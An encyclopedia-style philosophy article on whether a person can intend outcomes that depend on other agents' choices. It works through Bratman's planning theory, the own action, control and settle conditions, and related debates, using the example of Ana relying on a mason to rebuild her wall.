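# Intentions that depend on other agents: commitment to states of the world and influence on what others do

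## What it is to intend something

An intention is a state of mind in which a person has settled on doing something or bringing something about. Philosophers of action study intentions to explain how thinking leads to doing, and moral philosophers and lawyers care about them because blame often depends on what somebody meant to do. People mostly intend to do things themselves, but they also commit themselves to results that require somebody else to act, and that person may decide not to. For example, a mother may be set on her son finishing his homework, or a client on a builder closing the roof before winter. Philosophers and logicians disagree about whether such a commitment is an intention and, if it is, how it works.

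Suppose Ana's garden wall has collapsed, and she is set on having it rebuilt by Friday. She cannot lay bricks, but a mason named Ben lives nearby.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word "intention". On Monday Ana intends to phone Ben the next day, which is an intention for the future. On Tuesday she looks up his number with the intention of phoning him. When she dials, she dials intentionally. Her commitment to the wall, if it fits any of these uses, is an intention for the future.

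### Wanting, believing, intending

Ana wants a new wall, and she also wants to spend the same money on a holiday. She can reasonably want both while knowing she cannot have both, but she would be making a mistake in reasoning if she *intended* both. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) draws this contrast in *Two Faces of Intention* with the case of a man who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, knowing that he has time for only one. Rodenhäuser, in *Intentions in Interaction*, gives the example that someone can consistently order beer while desiring wine, but not while intending to order wine.

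Beliefs also differ from intentions in how people respond when the world doesn't match them. If Ana believes that it will rain on Thursday and the day stays dry, she corrects her belief. But if there is still a heap of rubble in the garden on Thursday evening, she tries to do something about the rubble rather than correct her commitment to the wall.

An intention is more than a desire and a belief together. Ana wants the wall more than anything else the money could buy, and, knowing herself, she is confident that she will end up paying for it. But she is still considering whether to do so, and has not yet decided. Choices between equally attractive options also suggest that intentions are something more. Ana likes red brick and yellow brick equally well. Once she picks red, she looks for mortar that goes with it, although she likes yellow as much as before. Bratman takes such choices as a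 sign that intentions are states of their own kind.

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues instead that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs, and addresses the facts that Bratman had used against this view. Sinhababu and Bratman disagree about what an intention is made of, but much less about what it does, which is the part that matters for Ana and Ben.

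### Ana's week

The standard account of what intentions do is the planning theory, which Bratman set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). It starts from the question of why people intend things in advance instead of deciding when the moment comes. Bratman gives two answers in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). First, deliberation takes time and effort, which are often unavailable at the moment of action, so it helps to deliberate early and store the result. Second, people have to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves, which they can do only if some things about the future are already fixed.

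On Monday, Ana decides to have the wall rebuilt by Friday. The decision *settles her deliberation*, meaning that she stops asking whether to have it rebuilt this week. Her plan is still partial, because she has worked out almost none of the steps in between.

So she now faces *the question of means*, such as who will lay the bricks. Bratman holds that a plan can start out sketchy, but its owner must fill in whatever she believes she needs to settle by now for it to succeed. Otherwise she is what he calls means-end incoherent. Someone who supposedly intends to have a wall built by Friday, but by Thursday night hasn't thought about who will build it, is either irrational or doesn't intend it.

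A person's existing plans *rule out incompatible ones*. A building firm in town could start work for Ana on Wednesday at eight if someone let the men in, but she will be driving her father to the hospital then, so she rejects the firm before comparing prices. Bratman gives a similar example. He intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and needs to get to the airport. He has promised the afternoon to an old friend, so he rules out the afternoon limousine. That leaves a cab and a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for those two. Existing plans can also rule out new goals. When a friend proposes lunch in Ana's garden on Thursday, Ana says no because there will be sand all over the lawn.

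She settles on Ben and plans to phone him at six on Tuesday. When she notices that it is six, she phones. This is what Bratman means by saying that an intention *controls conduct*. A desire to phone would have been one influence among others, and she might have had it at six and gone on reading.

On Wednesday Ana walks past a shop that is selling fence panels at half price. Donald Davidson, whose earlier theory Bratman is arguing against, compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems best given present information, and on that view new information reopens the question. Bratman thinks this underrates the stability of intentions. Some news does oblige Ana to reconsider, such as learning that she cannot have a wall by Friday at all. Other news, such as a further reason in favour of the wall, gives her no cause to. The half-price panels are an intermediate case. Suppose, for illustration,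 that a fence would be worth £50 more to her than the wall, but that reopening the question would cost her £80 in time and in arrangements she would have to undo. She would switch to the fence if she reconsidered, but she does better not to reconsider. If the fence were worth £150 more, she would do better to reconsider.

People don't calculate whether each piece of news warrants reconsidering a plan, and doing so would already be a form of reconsidering. They decide by habit which news to take seriously. Bratman therefore assesses the habits. If a habit of sticking to plans serves a person's rational desires well enough over the long run, it is reasonable for her to stick to her plan when the habit leads her to, even if a fresh look would have changed her mind.

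This raises a problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a dilemma. If the good reasons for having the habit carry over to each action it produces, then merely deciding on something gives Ana a reason to do it, and a foolish decision could help justify itself. If they don't carry over, then Ana acts unreasonably on Wednesday, out of a reasonable habit. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) concedes that the appeal to the practical benefits of planning needs supplementing, and adds that consistency, coherence and stability are among the conditions a planner must meet to govern herself. Philosophers still dispute whether this repairs the theory, but their dispute is about why Ana *ought* to stick to her plans and hardly affects the description of her week.

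### How strict the demands are

A person's intentions are weakly consistent if they could all go into one plan without contradiction. They are strongly consistent if she could carry out that whole plan while all her beliefs were true. In the 1984 paper, Bratman requires strong consistency, other things equal, and uses this requirement in an argument that bears on Ana's case.

Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand. In each he steers a missile at a target. Both games are hard, there is a reward for hitting either target, and he knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both. Playing both is sensible because it raises his chance of hitting one. Suppose he hits the first target by skill, in just the way he was trying to. He has surely hit it intentionally. But if he also intended to hit it, then he equally intended to hit the other, because he was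 trying just as hard with the other hand. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not fulfil together, which is irrational, and he was not being irrational. Bratman concludes that he did not intend to hit either target and was only trying to hit each.

So a person can work hard and skilfully towards a result without, strictly, intending it. If that is right, Ana's phoning and planning do not by themselves prove that she intends a rebuilt wall; she has to be committed to it in the way that shapes the rest of her plans. Hugh McCann objected that Bratman now needs a second state, very like intention, to account for the trying. McCann thought it would be simpler to say that the player intends both hits and that the demand for consistency does not always hold. On his view, trying for a result is closer to intending it than it is on Bratman's.

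Some philosophers think Ana must also believe that the wall will go up. Paul Grice noticed that "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds peculiar, as it would if intending included believing that one will succeed. Bratman requires much less. He holds that one cannot rationally intend what one believes one cannot do, but that one can intend something while doubting that one will succeed. Allowing for doubt is harmless when the doubt is about one's own aim at a video game, but less so when Ana's doubt is about Ben.

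### Intending to and intending that

Two different phrases describe Ana's state of mind on Tuesday. She intends *to* phone Ben, and she intends *that* the wall stand again by Friday. Intending to is being committed to doing something oneself. Intending that is being committed to a state of affairs, whoever's action brings it about. Rodenhäuser marks nearly the same line with "intentions to act", which answer the question what course of action someone means to pursue, and "intentions to achieve", which answer the question what state of affairs she means to arrive at. (The commitment in either case is a matter of having settled on something. Ana has promised nobody a wall.)

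Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something or intending that something be the case is more basic. Michael Thompson and others treat intending to as basic. They point out that "I intend that the wall stand again" can always be recast as "I intend to bring it about that the wall stands again", while translating in the other direction can change the meaning. "I intend that I will have got home" sounds compatible with being willing to be carried there asleep, which is not what "I intend to go home" means. Wayne Davis and Luca Ferrero instead treat intending that as basic. For them, to intend to go home is to intend that one will get home by going there. On Thompson's view, Ana's commitment to the wall is shorthand for a commitment to do something herself. On Davis and Ferrero's view, her plan to phone Ben is a special case of commitment to a state of affairs.

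For many results the choice makes little practical difference, because the person who intends the result also produces it. If Ana could lay bricks, she would intend that the wall stand again and intend to build it. But if Ben has to lay them, she can intend that the wall stand again without intending to build it herself.

Ana's commitment to the wall affected only Ana. It ended her deliberation, but Ben had not begun his. It led her to look for means, and those she found were things for her to do, such as making a phone call. It ruled out a lunch on Thursday for her, but Ben may still give his Thursday to another customer. The gap is widest in conduct. Ana's intention to phone led her to phone at six on Tuesday, but her commitment to the wall, however firm, leads to no bricklaying when the work is due to start at eight on Thursday. If Ben starts laying bricks, he acts on an intention of his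 own.

Intentions are easier to model when they cover only the agent's own actions. In Rodenhäuser's formal model, an intention is a set of possible actions, each with a precondition, an effect, and a condition under which the agent may stop. In one example, Jane intends to shout until the rescue team finds her. The stopping condition depends entirely on other people, but all she intends to *do* is shout. This lets Rodenhäuser assume that agents have full control over carrying out their intentions, which would be absurd if Jane's intention were to be found.

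Ana's plan also depends on things other than people. The mortar has to set, but once she knows the weather she can more or less count on that. She can't count on Ben in the same way, because he has alternatives. He can weigh her job against a better-paid one and turn her down, or accept and not come. It is not always easy to separate one's own action from other people's. Bratman's stock example of something a person intends to do is flying home to San Francisco, which takes a pilot, and his plan also includes a spouse who will meet him when he lands. The pilot's part is easy to overlook because a scheduled flight leaves regardless of what any one passenger intends. Ben, by contrast, will not build the wall unless something leads him to do it.

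One of the three remaining questions is whether Ana's commitment to the wall is an intention at all. Some philosophers hold that people can intend only their own actions. Others hold that people can intend only what they believe they control, or only what they believe their intending settles. On any of these views, "Ana intends that the wall stand again" may need rewording or may be false.

Ana's commitment can affect Ben's choice only through her actions. She influences him when what she does changes his options, payoffs or beliefs in a way that leads him to choose differently.

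Suppose Ben tells Ana on the phone that he will come on Thursday. Bridewell (2022) observes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* that when people announce their plans, others can predict what they will do by assuming that people mostly carry out their intentions, and can make their own plans accordingly. Relying on what Ben said, Ana turns down the lunch and stops looking for another mason. But Ben may have said Thursday only to get her off the phone, or he may have meant it and then had his van break down on Wednesday night. The last question is what happens to Ana's commitment, and to the plans that depend on it, when she cannot rely on what Ben told her.

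## Whether an intention can be about another agent's action

Ana can intend to phone Ben, but philosophers disagree about whether she can also intend that Ben rebuild the wall. Under the own action condition, a person can intend only her own actions, so Ana cannot. Annette Baier, who defended the condition in the 1970s, wrote of her intentions that "they must be directed upon, they must concern, my own future actions". Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, quotes Baier and then argues that the condition is false, though he grants that the condition may look too obvious to be interesting.

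If the condition is true, Ana's commitment to the wall divides into separate parts. She intends to phone Ben, pay him and keep the garden clear on Thursday. She can want Ben to lay the bricks, and hope or expect that he will, but she can't intend it.

### Reasons for the condition

Part of the condition's appeal comes from grammar. People usually say they intend *to* do something, and listeners understand that the speaker will do it. "I intend to leave" can't mean that somebody else will leave. A defender of the condition can treat "Ana intends that the wall stand again" as shorthand, as Thompson does.

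Similarly, Aristotle wrote that people may wish for a particular athlete to win, but nobody chooses this, since "we choose only what we believe might be attained through our own agency". Ana can choose when to phone and how much to offer, but Ben chooses whether to come.

In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001), who study how people understand each other's behaviour, quote Aristotle's remark and speculate about the reason for it. They suggest that a desire can be about anything because it affects action only through other states of mind, as a desire for world peace does through beliefs about what promotes peace. An intention, on their account, is the last state of mind before an action, so it has to specify which action to perform. This fits Ana's intention at six on Tuesday, which makes her dial, better than it fits her commitment on Monday, when there was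 no action to start yet. If people have intentions for the future, then some intentions lead to action only through further thinking.

In 1983, John Searle argued from a case in which a man's arm is rigged so that whenever he tries to raise it, another person makes it go up. Searle thinks that raising the arm is then the other person's action. If the man knows about the arrangement and wants his arm up, his own action is getting the other person to raise it. In the same way, Ben builds the wall and Ana gets him to build it.

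But Searle's case supports something weaker than the own action condition. Blomberg (2011), in *Socially Extended Intentions-in-Action*, separates intending to perform another person's action from intending that she perform it. A host can't intend to perform his guest's act of leaving before midnight, but he may well intend that she leave before midnight. Ana can agree that the bricklaying will be Ben's action and nobody else's, and still intend that he do it. (Blomberg doubts that even performing another's action is always off limits. He thinks that when two skilled ice dancers perform a lift, each may intend to perform the whole move, which belongs to both. Ana and Ben are nothing like that.)

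Ferrero also lists David Velleman and Frederick Stoutland among the condition's defenders. Velleman worries that deciding means settling a question, and Ben is the one who settles whether he comes. Stoutland is interested in people who act together, and *The Ontology of Social Agency* (2008) treats social groups as agents with their own intentions and reasons. On this view, no violinist in an orchestra needs to intend what the others play, because the orchestra can intend the performance. This doesn't help with Ana's case on Monday, because Ben hasn't yet heard about the wall.

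### The piggy-back reading

People talk as though they could intend what others do. They say that a father intends that his son clean his room, or that a host intends that two of his guests sit together. A defender of the own action condition has to explain what such sentences mean. *Objects of intention* (Vermazen 1993) discusses the usual answer, which is that such intentions "ride piggy-back on intentions to act". On this reading, "Ana intends that Ben build the wall" may be true, but it means that Ana intends to do something to bring it about that Ben builds the wall. For the reading to have a definite meaning, the "something" has to be an act that Ana believes would cause Ben to build, make it likelier that he builds, or be part of his building.

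This works very well for Tuesday, when Ana is about to phone, because the call is such an act. It also helps that one person's action can depend on the decisions of many others. Blomberg, taking up an example of Searle's, points out that Gavrilo Princip struck a blow against Austria when he shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, although most of what followed depended on what other people decided to do. So perhaps Ana can truthfully say "I'm rebuilding my garden wall" while Ben lays every brick, and the defender can point to this as an action of Ana's own that she can intend.

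Ludwig (2016), in *From individual to plural agency*, gives an argument for the reading. It goes roughly like this:

1. Beliefs and intentions have satisfaction conditions, which are what it takes for a belief to be true or for an intention to succeed. These conditions give the content of the belief or intention. A belief that it is raining is true if it is raining, and that it is raining is what the person believes.
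2. An intention succeeds only if the person carries it out.
3. A person carries out an intention only if it leads her to do something that she sees as connected with the intended result.
4. So the content of an intention includes the person's doing something towards the result. To intend that the wall stand again is to intend to bring it about that the wall stands again.

Ludwig uses an example to support the claim that carrying out an intention requires doing something. A host intends that Bud and Pearl sit next to each other at his party, but he forgets to invite them. They hear about the party from someone else, come anyway, and happen to sit side by side. The host got what he wanted, but it would be odd to say that he carried out his intention. Ludwig's explanation is that the host did nothing in pursuit of it.

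The verdict on the host is hard to dispute, but the explanation is less secure, because the host not only failed to act but also forgot the whole matter, so his intention had no effect on anything he thought or did. Suppose instead that he remembers it, and never considers inviting Sally because he believes that Bud and Pearl will sit together as long as she stays away. Bud and Pearl come and sit together. His intention now seems to have succeeded, although it only kept him from inviting Sally. Ludwig could reply that leaving Sally out is something the host did, but then "doing something" has to include many cases in which people merely refrain from acting.

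### When there is nothing left to do

Harry Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he doesn't steer or brake, though he is ready to. Suppose he intends that the car reach a certain spot at the bottom of the hill, and it does. He seems to have carried out his intention without intervening. Ferrero agrees that people can achieve things by watching a favourable course of events and being ready to correct it.

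If "doing something" means intervening, the driver is a counterexample. A defender of Ludwig's argument can reply that watching the road is also doing something. But in that sense every intention that guides a person leads her to do something, and it becomes hard to believe that the content of an intention includes everything its success requires. The driver's goal is to get the car to the spot, and watching the road is not a further goal, so his intention can succeed only through something he doesn't intend.

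In a discussion at *The 12th biennal collective intentionality conference* (2020), a defender of the principle that satisfaction conditions give content replied that critics treat these conditions as coarser than Searle meant them to be. According to the defender, the conditions are as fine-grained as the contents that determine them, so two conditions could be met in exactly the same cases and still be different. This reply may rescue the principle, but it makes the principle less useful in an argument about what people can intend, because one would have to know what the driver intends before one could say exactly what his success consists in.

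Critics of the piggy-back reading also use the case of a general who one morning orders his troops to march south the next day. He is certain that they will obey and believes he has nothing more to do, so by the afternoon he no longer intends to do anything to bring the march about. On the piggy-back reading, he has therefore stopped intending that the troops march. Critics argue that he still intends it. If a lieutenant asked him that afternoon whether he intends the troops to march south, he would say yes. It would also be irrational for him to plan to cut the troops' provisions if he believed that this would stop the march, but it would not be irrational if he merely wished that they would march.

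The defender can point to other things the general might intend in the afternoon, such as not changing his mind, keeping track of the march and making no plans that conflict with it. The general is no doubt ready to do all of this, but people are ready to do many things they don't intend to do, and he is thinking about his troops rather than his own mind. If keeping track of the march were one of his goals, he would also have to monitor how well he was doing it.

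The same defender gives a better answer in the conference discussion, saying that when a traveller is already on the way to the airport, his intention changes into a conditional one, to intervene if needed. Likewise, the general may intend to send a second order if the first goes astray. That is plausible, and it explains why he would correct the lieutenant. But if the general knows he has lost all contact with his troops, he can no longer intervene, so it is hard to see how he could intend to intervene if needed. Yet he still seems to be making a mistake if he is set on the march and also plans to blow up a bridge that the troops have to cross. The defender may say that by this point the general only hopes for the march. The two sides then disagree about whether a settled goal that still rules out conflicting plans is an intention when the person who holds it has nothing left to do towards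 it. On the planning theory it is, because ruling out conflicting plans is a large part of what intentions are for.

Ana is in a similar position on Wednesday, though with much less certainty. She has phoned, Ben has said yes, and unless something goes wrong she has nothing left to do about the bricks.

### Starting from oneself without being about oneself

Ludwig, like Searle, thinks that the content of an intention is whatever its success requires. Ferrero had already objected that Searle's version of this idea conflates what identifies an intention, what makes it correct to hold, and what counts as carrying it out.

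An intention's goal determines which intention it is. Ana's intention that the wall stand again differs from her intention that her father get to the hospital because the goals differ. Whether it is correct for her to have an intention depends on the standards for adopting, keeping and dropping intentions, and partly on whether she can attain the goal from her current situation. She carries out the intention only if it brings about the goal in the normal way. Suppose Ana is so busy rehearsing her phone call that she walks into Ben's ladder, and he rebuilds the wall to calm her down. She hasn't carried out her intention, because it didn't lead to the rebuilt wall in the normal way.

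These differences are easy to miss with beliefs, because the same condition both identifies the belief that it is raining and makes it correct. Other attitudes don't work this way. An assumption that it is raining, made for the sake of argument, may be in order on a dry day. Ferrero sees no reason why intentions should be like beliefs in this respect. The party host, then, intended that Bud and Pearl sit together and failed to carry out that intention. His failure doesn't show that the intention was about anything besides the seating.

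Ferrero's positive argument begins with what he calls aiming, which is simpler than intending. To aim at something is to keep it in view and steer towards it, correcting for setbacks and taking advantage of whatever helps, including other people. An agent who can foresee what others will do can therefore aim at results she will reach only through them. Intentions are more demanding than aims. They have to be stable and fit together, they reach further into the future, and they often come with a plan. But the demands for stability and fit apply to how a person handles her goal and don't restrict what the goal may be. A plan can become part of what she intends, but its steps don't all have to be hers. Ferrero sums this up by saying that execution is always *ab se* (it starts from oneself), while its target need not be *de se* (about oneself).

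He writes intentions in a notation that separates the goal from the expected means by putting the means in brackets. The notation gives four possible intentions for Ana, which differ in what she would do if another mason offered to rebuild the wall first.

| Ana intends that | Whose action appears, and where | If another mason offers first |
|---|---|---|
| the wall stand again | nobody's | she accepts |
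| (by way of my phoning Ben) the wall stand again | hers, as a means | she accepts and skips the call |
| (by way of Ben's building it) the wall stand again | Ben's, as a means | she accepts |
| the wall stand again by way of Ben's building it | Ben's, as part of the goal | she declines |

Ana has a social end, meaning an intended state that consists at least partly of another agent's action, only in the last row. She might have one if Ben had had a bad year and she wanted him to get the work. For most of her week she just wants a wall and expects to get it through Ben. But the own action condition rules out the top row too, since a standing wall is neither her action nor Ben's.

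Ferrero even thinks another person's action is a clearer example of something a person can intend than her own future action is. When Ana dials at six, she is continuing something she began when she formed the intention to phone, whereas Ben begins something separate when he picks up his trowel, with a goal and an intention of his own. Ana wants this separate undertaking to succeed. A person's own future action is separate in this way only in odd cases, such as when a man knows he will be too lazy to exercise tomorrow and sets a trap today that will make him do it.

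One could still defend the condition by saying that whatever Ana intends, she also aims at her own success in bringing it about. Ferrero accepts this in a sense, but points out that it is true of every intention. It therefore doesn't distinguish her intention about the wall from her intention about her father.

### Intending things to do

Campbell (2018), in *Propositionalism about intention*, objects that Ferrero assumes that goals are states of affairs. Many philosophers take the content of an intention to be a proposition, which can be true or false. On their view, to intend to wash the dishes is to intend that one will wash the dishes. The main alternative is that one intends something to do, such as washing the dishes, which is neither true nor false. Campbell calls such things "do-ables" and argues that the do-ables view should be the default and that the other side has to prove its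 case. One point in its favour is that it fits the way people talk, though she doesn't regard that as proof.

The choice matters because of a distinction, which Campbell associates with Baier, between intending to wash the dishes and intending to *get oneself* to wash them, for instance by promising oneself a glass of wine afterwards. "That I will wash the dishes" seems to describe both. A do-able describes them separately, because washing and getting oneself to wash are different things to do. Ferrero's account can also distinguish them, by taking the clean dishes as the goal in the ordinary case and one's own washing as the goal in the other.

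If *all* intentions were about do-ables, the own action condition would follow, since Ben's bricklaying isn't something for Ana to do. Campbell rejects this pure version because it turns every intention into an intention to act oneself, and she thinks some intentions are about what others do. Suppose Campbell bribes a friend, Mynn, to wash the dishes. She intends to bribe Mynn, but she also intends Mynn to wash the dishes, though she will succeed only if she does something to get Mynn to do it. So one can hold that Ana's intention to phone has a do-able as its content and still accept that Ana intends Ben to build.

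### How people use the words

Malle and Knobe asked how people distinguish intentions from desires, rather than what intentions really are. They first looked at 110 uses of "intend" in American newspapers and magazines and found that 97% of the active forms came with an infinitive, as in "I intend to drive". They then compared "intend", "plan" and "decide" with "want", "wish" and "hope" in about 400 sentences. What people intended, planned or decided concerned themselves 98% of the time, compared with 63% for what they wanted, wished or hoped. In one of the few exceptions, somebody intended a bomb for a certain use.

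They also gave 109 college students sentences with the verb missing and asked them to pick the most appropriate of five verbs. For "Enja _____ her husband to pick up their daughter from the airport", 85% chose "wanted" and 8% "intended". For "I am serious: I _____ you to be back by midnight!", 93% chose "want" and 3% "intend". When "you" was left out, so that the speaker was the one coming back, 82% chose "intend", "plan" or "decide".

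These results are weaker evidence for the own action condition than they seem. Enja can clearly hope that her husband will go to the airport, yet no student chose "hoped", which must be because "Enja hoped her husband to pick up their daughter" is bad English. "Planned" and "decided" don't fit the sentence either. That leaves "wanted" and "intended", and since people normally want what they intend, a student who chose "wanted" may still think that Enja intended it. A sentence with "that" would have been a fairer test. Malle and Knobe warn against reading much into the few who chose an intention verb, because the items came in a 40-minute questionnaire that didn't hold everyone's attention, and about 5% of the students were not native speakers.

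Other sentences in the study support calling Ana's attitude an intention. When a woman had already given notice at work, 84% of the students chose an intention verb for her move to Europe, compared with 15% when the move was a childhood dream for "some day". Malle and Knobe conclude that people look for signs of commitment, such as early investments and alternatives given up. Ana shows such signs, since she has turned down a lunch and stopped looking for other masons. But on their model, people first check whether the attitude concerns the person's own action, and if it doesn't, they call it a desire, however committed the person is. The "I am serious" sentence comes closest to testing this, but it conveys firmness without mentioning anything the speaker has given up.

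Malle and Knobe acknowledge that people sometimes say things like "I intend you to marry my cousin's son". They suggest that such sentences may be improper English, a stretched use of "intend", or short for "I intend to bring it about that you marry him". The last suggestion is the piggy-back reading again, and counting words in newspapers can't show that it is correct. Ferrero instead thinks infinitives are so common because speakers mention their own steps, which are usually what listeners most need to hear about.

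Usage is good evidence about what the word "intend" means and what people infer when they hear it. If English speakers reserved the word for a person's own actions, philosophers might need another name for Ana's state of mind. But she would still have stopped deliberating about the wall, and would still be looking for means and turning down lunches because of it.

Malle and Knobe also think that people won't ascribe an intention to someone who is confident that the result is beyond her control. On their view, a woman who buys a lottery ticket doesn't intend to win the jackpot, even if she says she bought it "with the intention of winning". Ana has more influence over Ben than the woman has over the draw, but much less than the general has over his troops.

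## How much control an intention requires

Even if Ferrero is right that Ana can intend things other than her own actions, she may be unable to intend that Ben rebuild the wall, because Ben decides whether to rebuild it. Philosophers have proposed two conditions on intention that would rule out Ana's intention for this reason.

Under the control condition, a person can intend only what she believes she can control. On the more sensible version of this condition, she believes she controls a result if, given what else she expects to happen, she believes that it would come about if she intended it, at least partly because she intended it. The condition can't require control over everything the result depends on, since people intend to take the train to San Francisco when they expect it to turn up, even though they have no control over whether it does.

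Under the settle condition, a person can intend only what she believes her intending settles. Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, states this precisely as the requirement that a person may intend to do something only if she believes that if she intends to do it, she will do it. Worded this way, the settle condition is hard to distinguish from the control condition, and several of the philosophers Alonso discusses use "up to you" and "within your control" interchangeably. Suppose Ben would drop everything for Ana, but she has no idea of this. She could settle what he does with one phone call, but she can't intend it under either condition, because both depend on what she believes.

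### Questions that are up to somebody

The argument for the settle condition rests on what it is to decide something. In *How To Share An Intention*, Velleman (1997) describes intentions as the attitudes with which people resolve questions that are up to them. When Ana decides to go for a walk, her decision makes her go and also makes her regard her going as fixed. Velleman calls this settling an issue "both actually and notionally". On his account, a question is up to Ana if no answer is right beforehand, because whichever answer she arrives at will become the right one. Whether Ben comes on Thursday isn't such a question, because Ana's concluding that he will come, however firmly, doesn't make him come.

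Velleman makes an exception for authority. A boss or a commanding officer can decide what other people will do, because they will do what he tells them. Ana has no such authority over Ben. She can't regard his coming as something she has decided and also think that he is free to decide whether to come.

On Velleman's view, then, Ben's coming is Ana's *goal*. Velleman takes the distinction between goals and plans from Bratman and illustrates it with an academic who applies for a research fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year, knowing that he can't hold both. Applying for both is reasonable because the institutions will decide which he gets, if either. Having a goal motivates him to fill in the forms but doesn't settle the outcome. He can also intend to *try* for the fellowship, because trying is up to him. If he tries and fails, Velleman thinks, he can truthfully say that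 he did everything he was settled on doing. Likewise, Ana would intend to phone Ben and to try to get him to come.

### Predicting Ben

Bratman replied in "I Intend that We J" that one person's intention can settle what two people do, even though the other makes up his own mind, as long as the first can predict that the other will concur. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, explains this kind of reply by comparing it with planning around the weather. Someone can intend to get a tan at the beach this afternoon without controlling the sun, provided he can reasonably predict that it will shine. Similarly, if Ben has never refused Ana a small job, she can predict that he will say yes if she asks, and can treat the matter as settled once she has decided to ask, even though Ben is still as free to refuse as before.

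Velleman left his objection in print but added in a note that Bratman had refuted it. He kept a smaller complaint, that intentions about what "we" will do don't remove the puzzle of how two people can both decide one thing, though they put it in a solvable form.

Roth is less satisfied with the prediction reply. He criticises a simple version of it and says that Bratman's subtler version escapes the criticism. One of his worries is about partnership. Suppose a woman wants her friend to join a demonstration with her, and knows that he would never get round to it by himself. She suggests lunch downtown and a film a few hours later, predicting that he will join the protest when they come across it in between. He does, but Roth doubts that they have gone to the protest *together*, because she treated her friend as something to predict and make use of.

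Roth also argues that the prediction undermines itself. If two people are to do something together, each has to judge whether the other's intention will be effective. (It would be foolish to plan around a friend's intention to go shopping if his car has broken down and he can't get there another way.) But the other's intention will be effective only if the first person also intends to take part. So she has to predict her own intention before she has formed it, and that prediction leaves her nothing to decide.

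Neither worry affects Ana much. She wants a wall, and doesn't need Ben to be her partner in any demanding sense. She can also predict that he will come *if* she asks him, and this prediction doesn't settle whether she will ask.

The reply helps only people who can make such a prediction. Suppose Ana gives Ben a 40% chance of agreeing, and so doesn't believe that her intending the wall would lead to it. Bratman's conditions for shared intention, listed in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, don't cover this case either, because they require each person to believe that the joint activity will happen if both people's intentions persist. But Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, seeks sufficient conditions for shared intention and allows that there may be other ways to share one.

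At 40%, the wall is a recalcitrant end for Ana, meaning an intended state that she believes she can't control. If she is set on Ben building it, his building it is a recalcitrant social end. Under the control condition she can't have such an end, because nobody can intend anything they believe they can't control.

### Meeting for beers

One argument that people can intend recalcitrant social ends is based on the assumption that intentions, like other mental states, are defined by their role in a person's thinking and behaviour. If so, any state of mind that plays the role of an intention is an intention. The argument uses the planning theory's account of that role.

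The argument depends mostly on the next premise, that three dispositions are together enough to play this role. First, the person keeps her end stable, checking how close she is to it and adjusting what she does. Second, she rules out further ends that she believes would prevent it. Third, she looks for the means it requires and takes them if she can.

The last premise is that someone can have all three dispositions towards something that other people must do and that she doesn't believe she controls. If the premises are true, she can intend it.

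Suppose a man is set on meeting his friends for beers on Friday, though he knows they may have better things to do. He has stopped asking himself whether to arrange the evening, and he writes to everyone. One friend owes him money, and he decides not to mention the debt this week because the friend would then stay away. Whatever one calls his state of mind, he has the three dispositions, as does Ana on Tuesday, at 40%.

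The beers case also shows why predicting what others will do differs from being committed to it. Bratman gives the example of someone who believes he will offend somebody at a party because he is socially awkward. This belief gives him no reason to look for ways of offending people. If he thinks of something that would prevent the offence, he can do it and change his belief. Suppose Ana merely expects Ben to come on Thursday, and a firm offers to resurface her drive that day, which would keep his van out. She can accept the offer and stop expecting him. If she intends that he come, she has to turn the firm down or reconsider her intention.

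The argument's weakest claim is that three dispositions are enough. Gilbert Harman, whose view Alonso describes, thinks that an intention also lets a person take for granted that she will do what she intends, because intending involves believing that she will succeed. At 40%, Ana can't take Ben's coming for granted. If Harman is right, she lacks part of what an intention requires.

But people don't always take it for granted that they will do what they intend, even when they are confident. Suppose a woman intends to walk to work before it rains and is 99% sure she will. An umbrella is a nuisance to carry, but getting wet would be terrible, so she takes one, though she still intends to arrive before the rain. How far a person can rely on a result when making other plans seems to depend on how likely she thinks it is and what she would lose if it failed. This varies among things people clearly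 intend.

### Beating a better player

The control condition also has trouble with cases where nobody is trying to get anyone else to do anything. Suppose a chess player faces a much stronger opponent, but winning matters enough to him to be worth working for at poor odds. He studies his opponent's openings, goes to bed early and plays for a win. He doesn't believe that if he intends to win, he will. If he nevertheless intends to win, the control condition is false for a reason that has nothing to do with social ends.

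Harman takes the opposite view of chess, holding that a person wins intentionally only if winning is up to him, so that he can do it at will. Few serious games would then have an intentional winner. This is hard to accept, because somebody who beats a stronger player by carrying out a plan he prepared for weeks has not won by accident.

Alonso reconstructs Harman's argument from control to belief. The first assumption is that a person intends to do something only if she believes that she will do it if she intends to. The second is that a person who intends to do something believes that she intends to do it. Combining these two beliefs, she believes that she will do it. So a philosopher who accepts both assumptions can't allow that someone might intend to do something while doubting that she will succeed.

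Some everyday intentions do involve such doubt. Bratman plans to stop at a bookstore on the way home, although he knows that once he is on his bike he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and may ride straight past. He believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't. If this is an intention, and he knows he has it, then one of the assumptions in Harman's argument must be rejected, and the obvious one to reject is the assumption about control. The bookstore is a better example than the chess game because almost everyone would say that he intends to stop. He lacks control in the relevant sense only because he is forgetful, and Ana has a similar kind of doubt because Ben is free to refuse.

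### What has to be settled

Velleman's objection also depends on what "settle" means. It could mean at least four things, and none of them gives a condition that is both true and strong enough to rule out Ana's commitment to Ben's coming.

| To intend that Ben come, must Ana | Objection |
|---|---|
| make it the case that he comes? | People often fail to bring about what they intend. |
| believe that he will come? | What to do and what will happen are different questions, and someone can have answered the one and not the other. |
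| believe that she can make it the case that he comes? | This is the control condition, and the chess player doesn't meet it. |
| believe that she can make up her mind to pursue his coming? | Someone may think she is too torn to decide when she has in fact decided. Infants and some animals probably intend things without having any beliefs about their own minds. |

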